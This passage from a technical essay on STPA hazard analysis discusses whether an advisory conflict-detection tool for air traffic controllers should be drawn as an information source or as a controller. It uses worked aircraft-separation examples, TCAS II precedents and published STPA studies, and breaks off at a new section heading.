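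In the running example, A and B are each about 63.5 nautical miles from the crossing point when the prediction appears. If both keep to 450 knots, they will arrive together. If B averages 400 knots instead, it will still be 7 miles short of the crossing when A passes, and the two will never come closer than about 5.3 miles. A 50-knot change in one aircraft's speed is enough to make the prediction false, even though every position and speed the tool received was correct. An analyst who looks only for faulty sensors and lost data would miss this scenario.

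Forecasts are also harder to check than measurements. An air traffic controller can compare a suspicious radar position with a pilot's report, but has no such check on where B will be in eight minutes. Acting on a predicted conflict also makes it impossible to observe whether the conflict would have happened, because once A has descended to FL340, A and B will not lose separation either way. If the prediction was a false alarm, the air traffic controller will probably remember it as a conflict that the tool helped to prevent. A go-around predictor is easier to judge, because the aircraft usually lands or climbs away regardless of what the air traffic controller thought of the prediction.

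The analyst should write down the assumptions behind each forecast. For example, "Conflict in 480 seconds" becomes "Aircraft A and B will lose separation in 480 seconds if both keep their present speeds, tracks and levels". The panel need not show the longer version, but the analyst can derive a loss scenario from each condition in it.

### A place for the learned model and its data

A learned tool contains something much like a process model. It holds each aircraft's position and intentions, and projects them forward using patterns from past traffic. This model can differ from the air traffic controller's, and either can differ from the real traffic. If the diagram shows only an arrow labeled "advisory", the analyst can record that the advisory was wrong, but the diagram contains nothing that could explain why.

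The first things to examine are the tool's input arrows, which show what data it uses. Of the alerting tools that Humm and Abate compare, Short-Term Conflict Alert works mainly from surveillance data. Medium Term Conflict Detection works from flight plans and the clearances that air traffic controllers enter, so its forecast can be wrong if a controller doesn't enter a clearance. The SafeOPS model used position broadcasts from aircraft, which arrived roughly every ten seconds, and airport weather reports, which came out every 20 minutes. Neither source covers the reasons an air traffic controller might have for ordering a go-around, so the tool could predict only go-arounds that pilots initiate. Its output therefore could not support the conclusion that no go-around would occur.

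The people who build and change the tool also belong in the diagram. According to the survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), most STPA studies of systems with learned parts model the system in operation. Training happens earlier and somewhere else, so an analyst who draws only the operations room will miss it. A box for the developer, with arrows for training data and new model versions, is enough to begin with. Leveson and Thomas warn that outsiders can change software and its internal models directly, without the knowledge of the person supervising it. After an air traffic controller has spent several months learning when to trust a tool, the developer could replace the model without changing the panel.

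In the hospital study, Thomas and colleagues drew boxes for the software vendor and the hospitals' own IT team as well as the clinicians. They found that about a third of the rules behind the alerts came from the vendor, that the department was several versions behind on some of these, and that changes to things like order names could break a rule. Three or four people maintained about 4,000 rules, and they usually learned of a broken one only if a clinician reported it. Unlike that hand-written system, a learned model has no single rule that visibly breaks, so its users are even less likely to notice when changes in routes or traffic make its predictions worse.

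The tool's inputs are easier to analyze when the tool has its own box and horizontal arrow. An analyst can instead add these inputs to an estimator on the upward feedback path, but flight plans, weather and training data do not come from the aircraft under control, so the path soon stops resembling feedback.

### The case for treating advice as information

Both drawings show that the tool has no authority. The air traffic controller can read "A descend to FL340", dislike it and turn B instead, without asking permission or explaining why. Drawing the tool as a box above the air traffic controller would therefore misrepresent the operations room. Experienced analysts also draw advice as information. Thomas and colleagues list alerts, warnings and recommendations together with medical history as information that reaches clinicians, although their diagram also gives the software its own control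 actions.

Drawing the tool as a source of information also keeps responsibility with the air traffic controller. If the controller clears aircraft A into the path of aircraft C, the diagram shows a single controller issuing an unsafe clearance, and the loss scenarios explain what led to it. This matches the rules that people in the operations room work under. It also makes it harder for a developer to claim that the tool keeps aircraft apart, since the tool only supplies information.

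The drawings also avoid showing commands that do not exist. A downward arrow from the tool to the air traffic controller might lead a reader to look for procedures that require the controller to obey the tool, or to write requirements for an order that nobody gives. The feedback drawing also provides a ready-made list of causes, while the horizontal arrow keeps the tool visible as a separate thing that people hold beliefs about.

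An analyst can draw the tool as a source of information only if its advice is optional. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots must follow the resolution advisories of TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, so TCAS controls the pilots in some respects, despite the word "advisory". Air traffic controllers could be in the same position. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has raised the prospect of its members being "recommended, or even compelled" to follow a machine. If a unit's procedures required controllers to accept the tool's proposals, or to justify each refusal to a supervisor, the analyst could no longer defend drawing the tool as only a source of information.

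### When the message is already a decision

The main difficulty with drawing the tool as a source of information is that some of its outputs are control actions, even if the advice is entirely optional. "Conflict in 480 seconds" is a claim about the world that can be true or false, and the air traffic controller still has to decide what to do after reading it. "A descend to FL340" is a control action that already specifies the aircraft and the level, and it may enter the controller's control algorithm without changing what the controller believes.

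A defender of the information drawings can reply that someone who reads a proposal will infer that A and B are in conflict, that a descent would solve the problem and that FL340 is free. Each inference can be false, and the analyst can attach all three to the horizontal arrow. On the feedback path, the same three claims supply the missing content that can be right or wrong. This reply has some force, because it covers the case in which a neighbouring sector sends C to FL340 after the proposal appears and the air traffic controller still believes that the level is free.

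To see whether the reply is enough, the analyst can hold the air traffic controller's beliefs constant and ask whether the proposal could still change the clearance. Suppose that 400 seconds before the predicted loss of separation, the air traffic controller clears C to FL340 and remembers doing so. The panel still shows the proposal for A. With 200 seconds left and several other aircraft calling, the air traffic controller reads the proposal and gives the clearance by radio. The exchange takes 15 seconds and the crew needs another 20, so A starts down with 165 seconds left. If C is then 40 nautical miles ahead, the two aircraft are head-on at the same level and 5 nautical miles apart 140 seconds later.

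The air traffic controller's process model was accurate, and the controller could have told a colleague which aircraft was using FL340. But the controller didn't consult it, because the proposal had removed the reason to search for a free level. Without the proposal, the controller would have had to choose a level for A and would probably have thought of C. The tool therefore contributed to an unsafe clearance without giving anyone a false belief.

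This case is invented, so it cannot show how often people behave this way. Leveson and Thomas name complacency and overreliance on automation as growing problems. They also say that a control algorithm can become inadequate over time, which fits an air traffic controller who used to find a free level before speaking and now reads the panel and speaks. An analyst who examined the air traffic controller's decision-making closely could find the scenario with either drawing, but neither drawing connects the tool to it. Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, sort loss scenarios into four classes, which include unsafe feedback paths and unsafe controller behaviour. The information drawings direct attention to the path by which the advice arrives, but the problem in this case is the behaviour of the air traffic controller who receives it.

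Stale proposals raise the same difficulty. Leveson and Thomas discuss stale data together with commands that take effect too late. In their example of a late command, someone in the cockpit of a military aircraft ordered the bomb bay door to close while a maintenance worker's safety lock was holding it open. The command remained in force for hours, and when the worker released the lock, the door closed and killed him. A stale proposal is more like that command than a stale prediction is, because it is a choice that suited earlier circumstances and can still be carried out. A stale prediction gives the air traffic controller an outdated picture, which a glance at the radar display may correct.

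The boundary between predictions and proposals isn't always clear. If a unit trains its staff to stop a climb whenever a certain alert appears, the alert can trigger an action as directly as a proposal would. One tool can also produce both kinds of message. Humm and Abate note that the Tactical Controller Tool, which mainly warns of conflicts, may also suggest that an aircraft turn 10 degrees to the right. The analyst therefore has to look at what the air traffic controller still has to work out after receiving each message.

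An analyst who keeps the tool drawn as a source of information can partly make up for the weakness of that drawing by asking, for every proposal, what the air traffic controller would have checked without it. For "A descend to FL340", the controller would have checked the traffic at that level and the traffic about to arrive there. The analyst could also extend the tool's arrow past the process model and into the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas allow for an outside input that bears directly on a controller's decisions, but they describe it as a control input from another controller, so an analyst who draws that arrow has started to treat the tool as a controller.

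## Drawing the tool as a controller in its own right

An analyst who wants to examine "A descend to FL340" as a decision can draw the tool as a controller. Its box then contains a process model and a control algorithm, and an arrow labeled "proposed clearance: aircraft and level" leads from the box to the air traffic controller. In this diagram, the air traffic controller both issues clearances to aircraft and receives the tool's output.

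### What goes inside the tool's box

In the running example, the process model is the tool's picture of the traffic, including learned patterns such as how quickly a given type of aircraft descends. The control algorithm uses this picture to produce a proposal. The algorithm may be a ranking, which scores several manoeuvres (A down to FL340, A up to FL360, a turn for B) and shows the best one, or a policy, a learned rule that maps the traffic situation directly to one clearance. The analyst can ask the developer of a ranking tool for the rejected manoeuvres and their scores, but a policy may leave no such record.

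A single neural network may do the work of both parts. The analyst can still describe them separately, because a control structure shows functions and not physical components. The analyst can also work from responsibilities to beliefs to inputs, as for the air traffic controller:

| What the tool has to do | What its process model must contain | Input it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a manoeuvre when two aircraft will lose separation | Where A and B are and where they are going | Radar tracks and flight plans |
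| Propose only a level that will be free | Which aircraft are at FL340 or have clearance to it | Radar tracks and a record of clearances |
| Withdraw a proposal that is no longer safe | What the panel is showing and what has changed since | Panel status and new clearances |
| Take account of what the air traffic controller has decided | Whether A or B already has a new clearance | A record of spoken clearances |

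The last three rows depend on clearances, which the air traffic controller gives by voice. Unless somebody enters them into the system, the tool has to wait for the radar tracks to change. Even if the air traffic controller accepts the proposal at once, A does not start descending until 80 seconds after the proposal appears. If the air traffic controller uses all the spare time, the wait is 420 seconds.

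A refusal can cause more trouble than a delay. If the air traffic controller rejects the proposal and turns B to pass behind A, the tool keeps projecting B straight ahead until B's new track shows up. In that time, it might propose FL350 for a fourth aircraft, D, whose path now crosses B's. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing a control structure can by itself expose a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose safe control actions. An analyst who draws the tool only as a source of information has less reason to look for this missing feedback, since an instrument doesn't need feedback about what its reader did.

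### Testing the tool against the marks of control

Leveson and Thomas describe several marks of control but no single test that settles who controls whom.

Control involves purposeful decisions to achieve goals. One way to test for this is to change the goal and see whether the tool's message changes. Suppose the unit asks the developer to give more weight to saving fuel. The prediction "Conflict in 480 seconds" stays the same, because the aircraft are still on the same paths. The proposal "A descend to FL340" might become "A climb to FL360", since jets usually burn less fuel at higher levels. By this test, only the proposal involves a purposeful decision.

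A learned tool's actual goal depends on its training and may differ from the one in its specification. If the developer trained it to reproduce past clearances, the training rewarded it for matching those clearances and only indirectly for keeping aircraft separated. Some of those clearances may have depended on information missing from the data, such as a telephone call that led an air traffic controller to choose FL340. The analyst should write the training objective in the tool's box, next to the tasks its designers gave it.

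Supervision means monitoring lower-level parts of the system, having better information or ability to judge what they do, and guiding them or intervening. The tool monitors aircraft but not the air traffic controller. It may project traffic eight minutes ahead better than a person can, but it has no record of instructions that nobody has entered. If the air traffic controller clears aircraft A to a dangerous level, the tool does nothing. The air traffic controller supervises the tool by judging its proposals and rejecting bad ones. A version that checked every clearance and warned of mistakes would come closer to supervising the air traffic controller.

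Leveson and Thomas also relate a controller's place in the hierarchy to the breadth of its responsibilities. In their example, an automatic brake unit applies the brakes on landing, the crew decides when to land, and air traffic control manages many flights at once. The tool proposes a manoeuvre for one pair of aircraft, while the air traffic controller is responsible for all the traffic in the sector. The tool's narrower scope is another reason not to place it above the air traffic controller.

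The tool has no authority over the air traffic controller unless the unit's procedures give it some. Leveson and Thomas count some indirect influence as control, such as a manager setting priorities or an airline issuing standard procedures, but the manager and the airline both have authority.

Air traffic controllers' rejection of some proposals does not disqualify the tool as a controller, because control does not require every instruction to be followed. Crews sometimes refuse clearances, and air traffic control still controls them. Leveson and Thomas add that disregarding a control action can be right if it prevents a loss. Figures showing that air traffic controllers reject a third of all proposals would therefore not show that the tool lacks control. The more useful question is what a refusal requires. A crew that cannot accept a datalinked clearance answers UNABLE, whereas the air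 traffic controller can leave an unwanted proposal on the screen without responding.

The tool meets the criterion of purpose but not those of supervision and authority. Leveson and Thomas say only that control "typically" involves supervision and is "closely related" to authority, so neither is a strict condition. Their criteria count against placing the tool above the air traffic controller, but allow treating it as a limited kind of controller.

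### Other definitions of a controller

Other STPA guides define a controller differently. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written for the Finnish research centre VTT, defines it as an element that sends control actions to a controlled process or to a controller with less authority. This definition excludes the tool in the running example because its output goes only to a person with more authority.

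Berger's worked example shows that the rule is hard to apply. A traffic and mission control system sends an autonomous goods vehicle both a "drive command to route point" and "environmental data", and Berger treats both as control actions. The data is not a command, but its sender is above the vehicle in the hierarchy. Treating the data as a control action was useful because it led Berger to consider what happens if the data is missing or late in extraordinary conditions. However, the entry for providing the data unsafely describes a drive command that does not suit the conditions, which is a fault in the other control action. Analysts who rely on position alone may examine plain data from above as a command but leave out a finished proposal from a component drawn to the side.

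*From Silos to Systems* (2024), a paper on hazard analysis for AI systems, defines a controller more broadly, as any algorithm, person or organisation that can make decisions or perform actions to control something. The tool could qualify as an algorithm that makes decisions. But the paper also defines a control action as a constraint on the controlled process, and a proposal that the air traffic controller is free to ignore does not formally constrain anyone.

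The Eclipse Trustable Software Framework's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which applies STPA to software, lists five things that a controller must have: a goal, a way to affect the controlled process through control actions, a process model, a control algorithm and feedback. It does not list authority. The tool has a goal, a process model, a control algorithm and some feedback, though none about spoken clearances. The list doesn't settle whether the tool is a controller, because that depends on whether a proposal counts as a way to affect the traffic. It is still a good check on the drawing, because a missing item may be a flaw in the tool's design.

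SAE International, an engineering standards body, has tried to make the use of STPA more uniform. Its *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) defines the method's terminology, steps and expected deliverables, and organisations can use it to meet contractual or regulatory requirements. Practitioners from more than 47 companies helped to write it, according to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025). The standard sets out what an analysis requires, while SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) covers how to do it. In September 2023, SAE International also issued a separate appendix on analysing human-machine interaction, which is directly relevant to advisory tools. If a contract names the standard, the analyst should use its definition of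 a controller and record how that definition applies to the tool.

Guidance for civil aircraft was less settled in early 2025. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, reported that 60% of voting committee members (48 of 80) had approved an SAE draft, short of the 75% required. The draft is only for companies that use the standard safety assessment and development processes for aircraft, so it would not settle how to draw a tool used in an operations room.

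### Above, beside or below the air traffic controller

Because height in a control structure represents authority, the position of the tool's box makes a claim about who is in charge.

If the tool's box is above the air traffic controller, the diagram shows a chain of command from the tool to the air traffic controller to the crew. The tool's proposal is then an ordinary control action, and the UCA step covers it without special treatment. But the diagram also gives the tool authority that it lacks in the running example. This position suits a unit whose procedures require air traffic controllers to follow the tool.

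A box below the air traffic controller shows the tool as an assistant. Downward arrows represent what the air traffic controller can do to it, such as switching it off, dismissing a proposal or excluding a flight from its calculations. Crews have a similar relationship with the automatic brake unit in Leveson and Thomas's example, which they arm, monitor and disable if it malfunctions. Placing the tool below the air traffic controller represents authority correctly and helps the analyst find UCAs they might otherwise miss, such as excluding a flight while it is still in conflict with another aircraft.

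Unlike the brake unit, which commands the brakes, the tool has nothing below it to command. Its main output is the proposal, which now points upward and counts as feedback. The UCA step therefore skips the message that the analyst wanted to examine.

In the running example, the box is best placed beside the air traffic controller. Leveson and Thomas allow two controllers to be at the same level without controlling each other, and to communicate through horizontal arrows. By convention, though, these arrows carry information other than control actions and feedback, which the UCA step also skips. The analyst therefore has to add the proposal to the list of control actions by hand and note that it has no authority. This departs from standard notation, so the note has to stay with the diagram.

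This drawing looks much like the one in which a box beside the air traffic controller supplies information, but the box now contains a control algorithm as well as a process model, and the analyst includes its proposal among the control actions examined in the UCA step. If the air traffic controller can also change the tool's settings, the analyst can move the box slightly lower and add downward arrows for those commands.

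### The precedent of TCAS II

The collision avoidance system TCAS II is a useful precedent because it advises a pilot, who then flies the manoeuvre. Leveson (2004) used it to demonstrate an early form of STPA in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*. TCAS II shows pilots where nearby aircraft are and gives them escape manoeuvres called resolution advisories, such as "descend" or "don't descend". Leveson treated the resolution advisories as control actions. She also called air traffic control instructions "advisories" and treated those as control actions, so calling something an advisory did not stop her from classifying it as a control action.

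The hazard was a near midair collision, which she defined as two controlled aircraft violating minimum separation. She wrote separate lists of inadequate control actions for TCAS and for the pilot:

| Type | TCAS | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Gives no advisory that avoids the near collision | Takes no action to avoid it |
| Provided | Gives an advisory that reduces vertical separation | Takes an action that fails to avoid the near collision, or causes one |
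| Too late | Gives the advisory too late | Acts too late |
| Stopped too soon | Removes the advisory too soon | Stops the manoeuvre too soon |

Leveson then turned the entries for TCAS into constraints. For example, TCAS must give an advisory while the pilot still has enough time to avoid the near collision. She added that determining how much time is enough would require a human factors analysis. The 140-second limit in the running example serves the same purpose.

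Leveson also gave TCAS a process model covering its own aircraft, other aircraft and the state of the pilot's displays and controls. In one of her scenarios, a pilot restarts TCAS in flight. If the software defaults to an altitude of zero until it receives an altimeter reading, it gives no resolution advisories, because the design suppresses them below 500 feet to avoid interfering with landings. The pilot may believe the system is fully working. A conflict tool that restarts during a shift could have a similar problem if it lists FL340 as free because it has lost the record of earlier clearances. Leveson's modeling language provides an "unknown" value for such cases, so that the software doesn't use a default as if it were a known value.

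Leveson's analysis also dealt with conflicting advice. TCAS and air traffic control can both tell a pilot what to do, but the air traffic controller has no direct information about the resolution advisory. Leveson suggested that designers might require pilots always to follow TCAS, but pointed out that this would create another UCA to examine, in which the pilot does not follow TCAS when it conflicts with air traffic control.

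Leveson evaluated STPA by comparing her results with a fault tree that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had produced for the FAA. The fault tree had nearly 300 boxes for this one hazard, and she called it the best she had seen for a complex software-intensive system. Both analyses started from the incorrect control actions of each component, including TCAS, the pilot and the air traffic controller. Leveson found that STPA identified more inadequate control actions and explained them more fully.

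Some branches of the fault tree stopped when they reached a person. One ended with a pilot's action failing to avoid a near collision because of information on the traffic display. MITRE labeled this a human factors problem and did not analyze it further. An analyst using Leveson's method would go on to ask what information was missing, wrong or misleading, and why. Another branch ended with TCAS failing to issue an "Advisory Not OK" message. Years before certification, designers had replaced that feature with the reversal, which changes one aircraft's advisory when the other aircraft does not follow its own. The fault tree did not cover why a reversal might fail to appear.

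The fault tree also left out the factors behind the 2002 collision over Lake Constance, in which one pilot received conflicting instructions from TCAS and air traffic control and followed air traffic control. Leveson's analysis included that kind of conflict, but she acknowledged that she already knew about the accident and that hindsight might have influenced her. She had also developed STPA and built a formal model of TCAS II with her students, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. It is better evidence that analysts can treat advice as a control action. MITRE treated advice similarly in a fault tree, so the benefit does not depend on STPA alone.

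Unlike the conflict tool in the running example, TCAS issues resolution advisories that pilots are expected to follow. Leveson made the pilot responsible for implementing the escape manoeuvres and called the pilot the "actuator" for them, meaning the part that carries out a command. That term would not suit the air traffic controller, who has to decide whether a descent is a good idea before telling anyone to make it. There is therefore a stronger case for placing TCAS above its user in the control structure than for placing the conflict tool there.

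The logic inside the two systems may also differ. When Leveson investigated why TCAS might give no advisory, she could read the conditions for issuing one in a table. One condition required that neither aircraft be on the ground, which led her to examine how the software decides that an aircraft has landed. A learned ranking or policy may have no such readable conditions. The analyst can still use the controller drawing to identify which decisions to investigate, but will need tests and training records to explain them.

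### The case for a controller's box

The strongest reason to draw the tool as a controller is that its advice then goes through the UCA step. In the earlier example, the air traffic controller reads out the proposal for A after clearing C to FL340. If the tool is drawn as a source of information, the UCA is the air traffic controller's, and the tool appears later as one possible cause. Drawing the tool as a controller also gives it a UCA of its own, which is that it keeps proposing FL340 for A after C has been cleared to that level.

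Inverting this second UCA gives the developer a specific requirement that the tool must withdraw a proposal once another aircraft is cleared to the proposed level. The tool can do this only if it receives the clearance, so the analyst also has to deal with the missing record of spoken instructions. Requiring the air traffic controller to check the level would leave both defects in place.

The search for loss scenarios should find the same problem, which fits Leveson and Thomas's point that a mislabeled arrow seldom matters. But in that search the analyst has to think of the stale proposal as a cause of the clearance, whereas the UCA step examines every control action for the same four types of error. Leveson explained the gaps in MITRE's fault tree similarly, arguing that STPA provides criteria to follow, while a fault tree depends on the analyst's imagination.

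### False authority and blurred responsibility

The main objection to drawing the tool as a controller is that the diagram implies authority the tool doesn't have. A manager who sees it might write into the procedures that air traffic controllers should normally follow the tool. To address this, the analyst can place the tool's box beside the air traffic controller's, label the arrow between them "proposed clearance", and add a note that the air traffic controller may refuse without giving a reason. This answers the objection for people who read the whole analysis, but is less convincing for those who see only a copy of the diagram in a presentation, so the label has to make sense without the note.

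Drawing the tool above the air traffic controller makes the objection much harder to answer. The rule that control does not assume obedience doesn't help here. It covers recipients who fail to follow a command, and the air traffic controller has not received one.

Another objection is that drawing two controllers blurs responsibility. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers working in parallel can each make assumptions about what the other will do. The air traffic controller might assume the tool has checked FL340, while the developer assumes the air traffic controller will check it. After an accident, each could use the diagram to argue that the other was responsible.

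Part of this problem comes from the word "responsibility". In STPA it means a task that a part of the system has to perform, so software can have responsibilities, although legal and professional responsibility belongs to people and organisations. The analyst can therefore make the tool responsible for proposing only free levels and the air traffic controller responsible for issuing only safe clearances, and name the organisation that has to make the tool meet its requirement. Leveson lists the responsibilities of TCAS and the pilot separately in the same way, and a bad advisory does not remove any of the pilot's. If the tool and the air traffic controller both have to check FL340, the diagram should show this, and the analyst should find out whether they use independent data.

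Drawing the tool as a controller also adds work, since one bad proposal can produce a UCA for the tool and another for the air traffic controller. The extra entries are worthwhile when they lead to different remedies, such as having the tool withdraw a stale proposal and having the air traffic controller check the level before speaking. Applying the goal test to each output limits the number of entries. For example, "A descend to FL340" goes through the UCA step as a control action, but "Conflict in 480 seconds" does not because it is information.

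## Choosing a representation and completing the diagram

How an analyst draws the tool determines whether they examine its advice in the UCA step, but this choice may not change the results much. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect, because an analyst who overlooks a missing or delayed message in the UCA step will find it when writing loss scenarios.

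Two bad proposals in the running example can test this claim, one that appears too late and one that stays on the panel too long. The test must also cover the remaining way to draw the tool, in the same box as the air traffic controller.

### One box for the person and the tool

In this drawing, a single controller, perhaps labeled "sector control", receives radar positions and issues clearances. The prediction and the proposal do not appear in the diagram because they pass between two parts of the same box. Simplifications like this are normal in STPA. Leveson and Thomas start with one box for a flight crew, even though the crew may include three pilots.

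A shared box is useful while nobody has decided which tasks the software will perform, but it causes problems when the analyst fills in the process model. If the air traffic controller knows that C has clearance to FL340 and the tool's data doesn't include this, the box contains two conflicting process models. The analyst has to describe them separately to explain what went wrong, and might as well draw two boxes.

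### A late proposal and a stale proposal

Suppose the tool first shows "A descend to FL340" 120 seconds before A and B will lose separation, when they are about 26 nautical miles apart. The air traffic controller starts assessing the proposal at once, but assessing it, speaking the clearance and waiting for the crew to react take 80 seconds. A starts descending with 40 seconds left. At 1,000 feet a minute, it has descended only about 670 feet when the horizontal distance falls below 5 nautical miles.

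The stale proposal is "A descend to FL340", which the air traffic controller in the earlier case reads out after clearing C to that level.

| Drawing | Proposal | Step that reveals the problem | Most direct requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Late | Loss scenarios: delayed information | Show the proposal at least 140 s before the loss of separation | Developer |
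| Source of information | Stale | Loss scenarios: the person's beliefs or decision-making | Check the level before speaking | Air traffic controller |
| Separate controller | Late | UCA step, for the tool | Show the proposal at least 140 s before the loss of separation | Developer |
| Separate controller | Stale | UCA step, for the tool | Withdraw the proposal once another aircraft has clearance to the level | Developer, and whoever supplies the clearance data |
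| Shared box | Late | UCA step, for the box as a whole | Start the clearance at least 95 s before the loss of separation | Unclear until the analyst splits the box |
| Shared box | Stale | UCA step, for the box as a whole | Do not clear A to a level that C has clearance to use | Unclear until the analyst splits the box |

An analyst who completes the whole method will find both problems with any of the drawings, so the claim holds for finding problems. The late proposal fits the claim almost perfectly, because Leveson and Thomas mention delay as one of the faults. The information drawing and the controller drawing even produce the same requirement. The shared box does slightly worse because it does not show the 45 seconds that the air traffic controller needs to notice and assess the proposal, so the analyst gets a deadline for the clearance but none for the tool.

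The stale proposal is a harder test because nothing is missing or delayed. The message is on the panel, and the air traffic controller may remember clearing C. An analyst who has drawn the tool as information will look for the cause in the person's beliefs or decisions, and the obvious remedy will be to tell the person to check. If the tool is drawn as a controller, the analyst will start from its behaviour and require it to withdraw the proposal. Leveson and Thomas give a good reason to expect different drawings to produce the same scenarios, but the same scenario can lead to different requirements.

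### Where the claim may fail

The claim depends on the analyst reaching the loss scenarios, and the work grows in the later steps. *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* (Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar, 2013) assesses an STPA of a ground-based tool that gives air traffic controllers speed advisories for spacing aircraft. The MIT team that did the analysis identified 43 UCAs and nine high-level constraints. Each constraint expanded into 30 to 60 more specific requirements, roughly 270 to 540 in all, and the team lacked the resources for a fully detailed analysis. If an analyst draws a tool as information and runs out of time after the UCA step, the results will contain nothing about the tool.

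Harkleroad and colleagues also found that the early steps of the method were largely traceable and repeatable, but that analysts derived requirements from scenarios in a more ad hoc way. Leveson and Thomas published their handbook five years later, so practice may have improved. The finding still helps explain the different results for the stale proposal, because inverting a UCA is almost mechanical, unlike deriving a requirement from a scenario.

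The claim can also fail if the list of UCAs has gaps, because Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to start from a listed UCA and work backwards to its causes. For example, a unit might reuse an analysis from before it had the tool, in which the relevant UCA reads "clears an aircraft to a level where another aircraft is cruising". If C has clearance to FL340 but hasn't reached it, that UCA doesn't apply, and the analyst has none from which to work back to the stale proposal.

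An analysis can also find a problem without requiring anything of the tool. In the speed-advisory study, one requirement was that air traffic control must take appropriate action if an advisory is unsafe. Harkleroad and colleagues assigned it to air traffic control and to FAA procedures. That requirement alone would allow the tool to keep producing unsafe advisories. But they also noticed that the tool might not receive flight-plan changes, headings and other clearances, and suggested either giving it this information or training air traffic controllers to reject bad advisories. They preferred the first option because training does not enforce safe behaviour. Analysts can avoid this failure with any diagram by asking what the tool should have done differently in each scenario.

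The claim is weakest when two tools give conflicting advice. Suppose a second, fuel-saving tool proposes FL340 for C while the conflict tool proposes it for A. Both tools have correct data and the level is free, so each proposal is sound by itself. An analyst who checks each proposal as feedback will find no fault. If the analyst models both tools as controllers, the diagram shows two sources of instructions about the same airspace with no arrow between them. Leveson and Thomas list conflicting commands that nobody can detect or resolve among the flaws that a control structure can make obvious.

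Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, found a similar conflict in a planned system where aircraft follow agreed paths in space and time. Both air traffic control and an airline's operations centre could send approved paths to the same aircraft. One of their remedies was to change the control structure so the operations centre stops negotiating paths for active flights. An analyst is unlikely to think of that remedy if the diagram shows both senders only as sources of information.

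### How published analyses drew decision aids

A conformance monitor checks whether an aircraft is keeping to its agreed path and raises an alert if it isn't. Fleming and Leveson drew it as a sensor. Their method requires the analyst to give each part of a system a role and to justify the choice. Their definition of a sensor covers devices that combine measurements or report a simple state, such as on or off the path, and the monitor does this when it compares actual and intended positions. They could still write requirements for equipment, such as that the display should make a loss-of-separation alert more prominent than a conformance alert when both occur together.

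In their analysis of the In-Trail Procedure, Fleming and colleagues likewise treated the new cockpit equipment as a supplier of information, which helps the crew judge whether the distance to nearby aircraft meets the criteria for a climb or descent. They assigned the UCAs to the crew, such as starting the manoeuvre when the criteria are not met. The same paper includes a sketch of the path-based system, in which a single controller represents the whole air traffic control organisation. One of that controller's UCAs is approving a path that is "out of date", which is similar to the stale proposal in a shared box. The UCA step identifies the problem but does not establish whether a person or a program failed to notice the change.

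*A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) is an MIT thesis on managing urban air mobility, meaning short flights by small aircraft in and around cities. Its first diagram puts every air traffic management task in one shared box, an abstract controller, to keep assumptions to a minimum. Poh explains that the box does not imply any decision about whether one organisation or several will manage the traffic. The framework assigns tasks to particular people and systems after the analyst has compared several options.

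All three works come from Leveson's research group, so their agreement reflects the habits of one school. They also deal with monitors, measuring equipment and tasks not yet assigned, so they are less helpful for modeling a finished proposal that a person may ignore.

Recent studies of AI systems come closer to that case. *From Silos to Systems* includes an early-warning tool for sepsis in premature infants. The study treats the tool as a controller when physicians have to use it, because it then constrains their clinical decisions. This reasoning is good, but the study doesn't consistently separate a duty to use the tool from a duty to follow it. A hospital might require physicians to read every warning but let them decide how to respond. The tool has authority only if physicians must follow it or are penalized for departing from it.

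Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish an automated controller that a person uses from AI that assists a person inside the same controller box. They apply their method to a simpler arrangement and leave hybrid human-AI controllers for later work. An analyst who chooses a shared box therefore gets little help from the paper with the most important part, the interaction between the person and the software.

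### A rule for each type of output

The test and the published examples support choosing a drawing for each output instead of for the whole tool:

| Output | How to draw it | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: "A and B in conflict" | Information: feedback if it depends only on surveillance of the aircraft, otherwise a horizontal arrow | Staff must answer the alert with a fixed action |
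| Forecast: "Conflict in 480 seconds" | Information on a horizontal arrow, with its assumptions in the notes | The forecast comes with a suggested manoeuvre |
| Single proposal: "A descend to FL340" | Control action from a separate controller beside the air traffic controller, with a note that it has no authority | Procedures require people to follow it, in which case the tool belongs above them |
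| Click-to-send: the same proposal with a send button | Control action, as above, plus a component on the control path to the flight crew | The message goes out unless somebody objects, in which case the tool is no longer advisory-only |

A ranked list of manoeuvres should be modelled in the same way as a single proposal, because the tool selects which options to show and which to put first. The shared box works for a first draft, but the analyst should split it before assigning requirements.

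A click-to-send tool needs two places in the diagram because it chooses a manoeuvre and, after the click, carries the air traffic controller's command to the crew. Leveson and Thomas include cases in which a component on the control path receives a command correctly but responds wrongly. For example, the panel might replace "A descend to FL340" with "A descend to FL330" just as the air traffic controller clicks. Both proposals might be safe, so an analyst who checks only their quality would miss that the crew receives a clearance the air traffic controller never read.

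The analyst could also draw an ordinary proposal twice, as a control action and as information. This helps because a proposal can mislead people about the traffic as well as make a choice for them. In the speed-advisory study, one concern was that air traffic controllers might wrongly believe the tool had checked its advisories for conflicts. The analyst can spot this kind of mistake about what a message means most easily by treating the message as information.

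The disadvantage of drawing one proposal twice is that it can duplicate requirements. Harkleroad and colleagues found several duplicates in the speed-advisory analysis, and noted that STPA's tracing of requirements to hazards gives no direct way to spot duplicates or contradictions. With two drawings, the late case might produce a limit of 140 seconds in one place and 95 seconds in another. Both figures are right, since one runs from the appearance of the proposal and the other from the start of the clearance, but a developer who sees only the shorter one will build the wrong tool. It is better to keep one arrow for the proposal and list the beliefs it could create in a note beside it, which the analyst can use when writing loss scenarios.

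### Arrows from the air traffic controller back to the tool

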